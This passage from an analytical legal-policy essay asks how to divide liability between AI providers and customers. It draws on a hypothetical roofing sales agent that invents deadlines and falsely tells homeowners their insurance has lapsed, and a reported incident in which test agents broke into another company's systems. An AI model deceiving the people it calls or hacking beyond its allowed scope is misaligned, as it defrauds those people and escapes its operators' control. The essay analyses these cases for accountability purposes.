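Anthropic may have been unable, rather than unwilling, to monitor how Claude was used. A military is unlikely to let a supplier read its targeting records during a war, and Palantir stood between Anthropic and the people who used the system. Anthropic may also have had no practical way to stop a particular use, since it would first have had to know about it. Even full access to the records might not have shown who was responsible. If Claude had accurately summarised an old file that listed the school as a military building, the mistake would have been in the file, but if the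 file had been current and Claude had left out the school, the model would have been a much more direct cause.

American courts would probably not reach those questions anyway. In 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and some victims' families sued the government and the companies that had made the ship's air defence system. The Ninth Circuit dismissed both sets of claims in Koohi v. United States (1992) under an exception for the military's combatant activities in wartime.

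Whether Anthropic bears some moral responsibility is a separate question. It could not monitor each strike, but it could foresee this and decide whether to supply the model on those terms. In a deployment like this, the provider has its best chance to reduce the danger before the sale. It can test how the model handles old or contradictory intelligence, tell the buyer how often the model gets such cases wrong, and ask the buyer to report any strike that relied on the model's output and hit the wrong building. If the buyer refuses to report them, the provider will keep supplying the same model without learning whether it contributed to these mistakes.

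## Where the line should fall

Judges must apply the legal test for the claim in front of them, but legislators could start with the reasons a provider should pay for harm caused by a customer's deployment.

### Five reasons to hold a provider responsible

A provider might deserve to share responsibility because it controlled the feature that caused the harm, knew about this customer, wrote the harmful words, could easily have prevented the harm, or profited from this particular use.

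Control is the strongest reason to hold a provider responsible when nobody else has it. If a model invents deadlines for plumbers, dentists and roofers alike, only the provider can retrain it. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Brown (2023) points out that some businesses selling AI services lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. He wants regulators to require businesses to share information along the supply chain, so that one that finds a fault can report it to the supplier best placed to fix it. But controlling a feature doesn't mean that the provider should have removed it. A provider decides whether its voice tool can copy a real person's voice, a feature that can help a swindler impersonate somebody's grandson but can also let a patient who is losing his speech go on sounding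 like himself.

A provider's knowledge adds most to its responsibility when it has learned that a customer is cheating people, because it can drop that customer without inconveniencing anyone honest. But an engineer can know that a deployment will hurt some people and still be right to keep it running. For example, a hospital's triage assistant might miss one urgent case in 200, while nurses working without it miss one in 100.

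When a provider's engineer makes up a sales claim, the provider can hardly blame the customer for it. But the engineer may not be able to tell whether a sentence they add is true. If a shop gives the engineer an outdated refund policy to copy into the prompt, only the shop could have known it was false.

The argument from cheap prevention is that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it for the least money. Taken alone, this can lead to an unfair result. A homeowner who hears that his insurance has lapsed could phone his insurer for free in five minutes, so if cost were all that mattered, he would have to bear the loss himself.

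Profit is a good reason to suspect a provider that earns $50 for every inspection the agent books, because the provider gains from the lie. But almost every supplier earns something from its customers' use, and a provider that earns nothing can still do damage. If a provider gives its model to a food bank for free, and the model wrongly tells someone with a nut allergy that a cake is safe, charging nothing does not excuse the provider.

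None of these reasons is enough by itself, and they aren't equally important. Knowledge should matter most when the customer is deliberately cheating people. In an accident, it makes more sense to ask who made the choice that caused the harm and who could reasonably have caught it. Authorship and profit are mainly useful as evidence. A prompt's author probably made some of the choices in it, and a provider that earns a fee per booking has a motive to overlook how the agent gets bookings.

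### Who should do the checking

Suppose a roofing campaign has an expected harm of $200,000, such as a one in ten chance of costing homeowners $2 million. The provider can run simulated calls before the launch, which costs $20,000 and halves the expected harm. The roofing firm can pay people to listen to the real calls and correct false statements, which costs $150,000 and reduces the expected harm by 80%. The table shows the cost of the checks plus the remaining expected harm, assuming each check is equally effective whether or not the other is done.

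| Who checks | Cost of checks | Remaining harm | Total | Total if the provider can't see the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Provider | $20,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 | $210,000 |
| Customer | $150,000 | $40,000 | $190,000 | $190,000 |
| Both | $170,000 | $20,000 | $190,000 | $208,000 |

The provider should do the checking here, although the firm's check is more thorough. Once the provider has halved the harm, the firm would spend $150,000 to prevent another $80,000 in harm.

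In the last column, the provider doesn't know the firm's prompt, tools or call list, so its simulated calls are not much like the real ones and remove only 5% of the harm. They cost $20,000 and save $10,000, so the provider would do better to skip them, and the firm should do the checking.

A provider's involvement can change who ought to take care, even if the provider has done nothing wrong. If the provider's engineer builds the customer's agent, the engineer already knows what is in it, so it is worthwhile for the provider to check it. As a reason for treating involved providers differently, this is better than the idea that they have joined the customer's business.

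A provider could avoid the duty by arranging not to see the customer's prompt and call list, so the calculation should include the cost of getting access to them. If the provider could get access for $30,000, its check would bring the total to $150,000, still less than the firm's $190,000. Access is worth paying for up to $70,000. A provider shouldn't escape the duty merely because it hasn't asked for the prompt, but it has a much better excuse if its customer is a hospital that can't lawfully share its records.

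Such figures aren't available in real cases, and a jury would have to guess at most of them. The totals also combine the provider's expenses with the homeowners' losses without accounting for who bears each. Even after the cheapest check, homeowners can expect to lose $100,000, and someone still has to decide whether they should be compensated.

### Carelessness or strict liability

Under negligence, a provider that ran every sensible check owes the homeowners nothing, and they bear the remaining $100,000. Under strict liability, the provider pays even if it was careful. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for suing the developers of general-purpose models, partly because negligence takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose a model is worth $10 million a year to the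 public, earns its provider $1 million and causes $2 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. A provider that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 million a year and might withdraw the model, although the public is much better off with it.

The provider might instead raise its prices, so the argument is strongest where the provider can't charge the people who benefit. The argument also does little for the people who suffer the $2 million of harm, who may not be the people who receive the $10 million of benefits.

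Ramakrishnan would change negligence law in two ways that matter to the homeowners. First, courts would let people recover for financial or emotional harm when a model acts much like a person committing a serious wrong. Telling someone that his insurance has lapsed in order to sell him repairs looks a lot like fraud, so a homeowner who lost only money could sue for negligence even if no person intended to deceive him. Second, courts would adopt a malfunction doctrine borrowed from product liability. If a model's behavior closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect, the victim could get to a jury without further evidence of how the developer was careless.

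These changes would fill a gap, since homeowners can't inspect a provider's training methods. But the malfunction doctrine doesn't show whose carelessness was responsible. If the firm prompted the agent to give reasons it had no facts for, the lie may not be evidence that the model malfunctioned. A fair version would let the provider respond with tests of the same model under an ordinary prompt, and would be stricter with a provider whose engineer wrote the firm's prompt.

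Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked senators to think about strict liability for cases in which an AI agent kills or physically injures someone, or damages critical infrastructure (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He would apply it to both developers and deployers for serious injuries and deaths linked to cyber incidents, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Limiting strict liability to grave harms makes the proposal easier to accept, because it leaves most of a model's everyday mistakes to negligence law. The proposal doesn't settle how the developer and the deployer would split the damages.

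### What legislators have proposed

The most detailed American proposal on that question is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced that September. It went to a committee the same day, and BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* lists no later step. The bill would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about its product, and strictly liable for a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. The bill counts financial injury as harm, so the homeowners who lost only money could sue.

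The customer would be liable in the same way only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to drop the customer from the case on request if the developer was also a defendant and could pay.

This is too generous to customers. Suppose the roofing manager carelessly tells the agent to give homeowners specific reasons to hurry, without supplying any facts. He hasn't intentionally misused the model, and writing a prompt is what the provider expects customers to do. The firm could leave the case and the provider would be the only defendant, even if it had never seen the prompt. If the provider proved that its model was sound, the homeowners could get nothing under the bill. They might still be able to sue the firm under state law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

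The bill's drafting makes fine-tuning hard to classify. A change is a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. A provider that sells fine-tuning has presumably authorised it, so a customer could train an agent on misleading transcripts without substantially modifying anything. But the bill also defines a developer as anyone who designs a system, even for their own use, and design includes fine-tuning and choosing the training data. On that reading, the customer is a developer even without a substantial modification. The same definition would probably make a provider the developer of an agent that its engineers built for a customer, which is sensible because the engineers made the design choices.

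Hawley has since turned to AI agents that break into computers. He chaired a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, largely about an incident at OpenAI two months earlier. Liu reports testimony that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, and that roughly 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it had no customer to share responsibility with.

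At the time of the hearing, Hawley was planning a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He and Democrat Chris Murphy announced it the next day as the AI Agent Accountability Act, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as already introduced, while LaCasse mentions only plans to introduce it.

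*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a bill that would make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. A provider that tests its models' hacking skills will know that, so most cases would depend on the safeguards. The bill separates designing an agent from operating one, which works well unless the provider's engineer does both in a customer's office. The bill also wouldn't help the homeowners, because lying to someone on the phone isn't hacking.

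Other proposals are less developed. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). That could help people like the homeowners, who have no contract with anybody. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such a duty could lead a provider to test its model before anyone got hurt, but it wouldn't by itself compensate a victim.

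Colorado's AI law, as originally passed in 2024, required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Each had its own tasks, such as documenting the system or assessing its effects, and a company that did them would be presumed to have taken reasonable care. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, and legislators later postponed its start. Dividing the tasks in advance tells each company what to do, but the two lists can easily leave out the work of an engineer who is employed by one company and sits with the other.

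California has a simpler rule. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame another company. The rule rightly denies that excuse to both the provider and the customer, and leaves the court to divide responsibility between them. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* notes that the bills California's governor signed more recently don't require developers to build in a "kill switch". A bill he vetoed in 2024 would have required one.

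### Judging particular acts

None of these proposals gives much guidance on an engineer's ordinary working day. The table applies the reasons above to four kinds of work.

| Work | Should make the provider share responsibility | Should not | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Its staff train the agent to maximise bookings, with no penalty for false statements | It runs the customer's file through its standard service, with clear warnings | Its test shows that the tuned model lies more often, and it sends the customer the score |
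| Prompting | Its engineer deletes an instruction to admit uncertainty because it makes calls longer | Its engineer adds "Never make claims about someone's insurance" | Its software rewrites the prompt automatically to get more bookings |
| Monitoring | An employee confirms that the agent is lying and raises the firm's call limit | A scanner produces a flag that nobody has had time to read | It confirms the lie, warns the manager and waits a week |
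| Campaign design | Its engineer selects homeowners over 75 because they are easier to frighten | It publishes general figures on when people answer the phone | It takes a fee for every booking but gives no advice |

In every act in the second column, someone at the provider chose to accept a danger to the people on the phone, usually to get results. In the third column, the provider either left that choice to the customer or made the system safer.

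A warning about a tuned model should be enough only if the customer can use it. Suppose the provider's standard test finds that the share of deceptive answers has risen from 2% to 6%. A bank with its own AI team can investigate that, but a roofer who is emailed two percentages probably can't, and he may assume that the provider considers the model safe because it is still willing to run it. The provider already has the answers that failed the test, so it could easily send him ten of them and ask him to confirm that he has read them. If it doesn't, it should share responsibility for the kind of lie that the test revealed, but not for an unrelated mistake that no reasonable test would have found.

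The automatic prompt writer is a harder case. When the manager presses a button, the provider's software tests 500 versions of his prompt on simulated homeowners and keeps the one that gets the most bookings. Invented deadlines get bookings, so the winning version may well encourage the agent to invent them. The provider can argue that the tool is the same for everyone, that none of its employees read the result and that the manager chose the goal. These are good arguments against treating it as a participant in a fraud. But the provider also decided that the software would count bookings and ignore whether the agent told the truth. Only the provider can change that for all its customers, and doing so should be fairly easy. It should therefore share responsibility for the lies that the rewritten prompt causes, even though its only involvement with this firm was supplying an automated tool.

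How long a provider may wait to act after a warning should depend on the harm that waiting and shutting down the deployment would each do. The roofing agent makes 3,000 calls in two weeks. If it invents a deadline in one call out of 25, a week's delay means about 60 more false deadlines. Pausing a sales campaign for a day harms only the firm, so the provider should pause it at once and let the manager explain. Shutting down a hospital's triage assistant without notice could be more dangerous than leaving it on for another day while the staff prepare. If the provider can block only the false statement, it has little excuse for waiting in either case.

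The fee for each booking shouldn't by itself make the provider responsible. Advertising companies are often paid by results, even when their campaigns are honest. But the provider has to count the bookings to bill for them. If similar firms book inspections in 5% of their calls and this one does so in 15%, then 3,000 calls bring the provider $22,500 at $50 per booking, instead of the usual $7,500. The firm might have phoned a street with a lot of damaged roofs. But a provider earning three times the usual fee has a reason to read a few transcripts and the money to pay for it, and if it doesn't read any, a court should take that into account.

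### Paying for everything or only a share

Once both companies are at fault, the homeowners could be allowed to collect their whole loss from either one, or only its share from each. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility may also extend to a cloud company and to the user who gave an agent its task. A victim who can collect only a share from each defendant might therefore have to sue all four to recover the whole loss.

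The main argument for limiting each company's liability to its share of the harm is fairness to a company that was only slightly at fault. If a jury blames the provider for 5% of the harm and the roofing firm is bankrupt, full joint liability makes the provider pay twenty times its share. Providers might respond by refusing to help small businesses, which are the most likely to go bankrupt and often need the most help.

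Dividing liability by share of blame can make a worthwhile precaution unprofitable. In the earlier example, the provider could prevent $100,000 of expected harm by spending $20,000 on a check. If it skips the check and a jury would put 95% of the blame on a manager who lied deliberately, the provider can expect to pay $5,000, a quarter of what the check would have cost. The check would save the provider money only if its share of the blame exceeded 20%. Under full joint liability, the provider would expect to pay the whole $100,000 if the firm had no money, so it would save money by running the check. But this assumes all the victims sue and win. If only one in ten does, the provider expects to pay $10,000, and skipping the check is still cheaper.

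Somebody also has to bear the risk that the customer can't pay. The homeowners didn't choose the roofing firm and couldn't inspect its accounts, whereas the provider accepted the firm as a customer and could have asked for insurance or a deposit. Requiring either would be a small addition to a large contract for a provider that sends engineers to a customer for months. It would be much less reasonable to expect this of a provider that sells only access to its model to a million businesses.

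The best compromise is probably to make the provider jointly liable for the whole loss when it knew about the wrong or its own staff made the choice that caused the harm, and liable only for its share of the fault when it missed a problem in a system the customer had designed. Under the second rule, a provider may still find it cheaper not to check for problems, so a regulator would have to require the check directly. The parties would also argue about who made which choice, but courts have to decide that anyway to divide the fault. Some states use a cruder rule. In Texas, for example, a defendant normally has to pay for the whole loss only if it bears more than half of the blame, so a provider that knowingly helped could avoid full liability just because the customer behaved even worse.

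The AI LEAD Act doesn't make clear how much each company would owe if both contributed to the harm. Each would be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" its own conduct caused. "Jointly and severally" suggests that each could owe the full amount, whereas "portion" suggests that each owes only its own share. A court could read the clause as applying to harm that the companies caused together and that can't be divided between them, but the drafters should say so.

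### Whether a safe harbour would help

Liability can discourage other safety work besides monitoring. Ramakrishnan expects the prospect of lawsuits to make developers less willing to investigate and disclose risks that outsiders can't easily study, and concludes that liability has to be combined with regulation that applies before harm occurs. In *AI's existential legal crisis*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) similarly expect company lawyers to push for less candour, because an honest warning helps a plaintiff prove that the company foresaw the harm.

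A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it takes measures such as outside audits and public disclosures. Haykel (2025) calls this the "carrot" in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*. The stick is ordinary liability, and the net is a fund that compensates victims quickly without a finding of fault. A fund would suit the homeowners if nobody could find out whether the prompt or the model had caused the lie. But it would give companies little reason to improve unless those with worse records had to pay more into it.

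Full immunity is the easiest version to abuse. Suppose a provider pays $50,000 for a yearly audit of its general-purpose model and can't be sued over any deployment as a result. It no longer has a financial reason to spend $20,000 checking the roofing campaign, so the expected harm stays at $200,000. The audit may have been honest, but the auditor never saw the firm's prompt. The provider would also have an incentive to choose the most lenient auditor. The AI LEAD Act avoids this by letting a court consider compliance with safety rules as evidence in the developer's favour, without making it a complete defence.

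A rule that kept all of a provider's internal safety tests from juries would let the provider hide any embarrassing document by calling it a safety test. American federal courts already have a narrower rule. A victim can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was careless, but can use it to prove that the defendant controlled the thing repaired, if the defendant denies that. If a provider corrected the roofing firm's prompt after a homeowner fell, the homeowner couldn't use the correction to prove carelessness. But if the provider claimed that it had no power over the prompt, the homeowner could show the jury that the provider had changed it.

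A safe harbour for particular safety measures seems more useful. Under the AI LEAD Act, a change that "solely reduces or mitigates" a risk isn't a substantial modification. That wording protects customers, but the same idea could protect a provider's engineer who only adds a ban on discussing insurance to a prompt. The word "solely" matters because an engineer might also tell the agent to mention how quickly water ruins a ceiling, and call the whole edit a safety update. The protection should then cover the ban and leave the provider answerable for the line about the ceiling.

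Legislators could also protect providers that are candid about dangers. Courts can award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, against a company that knew of a danger and sold the product anyway. A law could spare a provider those extra damages if it promptly told the customer about the danger and took reasonable steps to fix it. The homeowners would still recover what they lost. A provider might try to exploit this by sending every customer a long list of possible problems, so the protection should require a warning about the specific problem. For example, "your agent told 12 people on Tuesday that their insurance had lapsed" would qualify, but a general warning that "models may produce inaccurate statements" would not.
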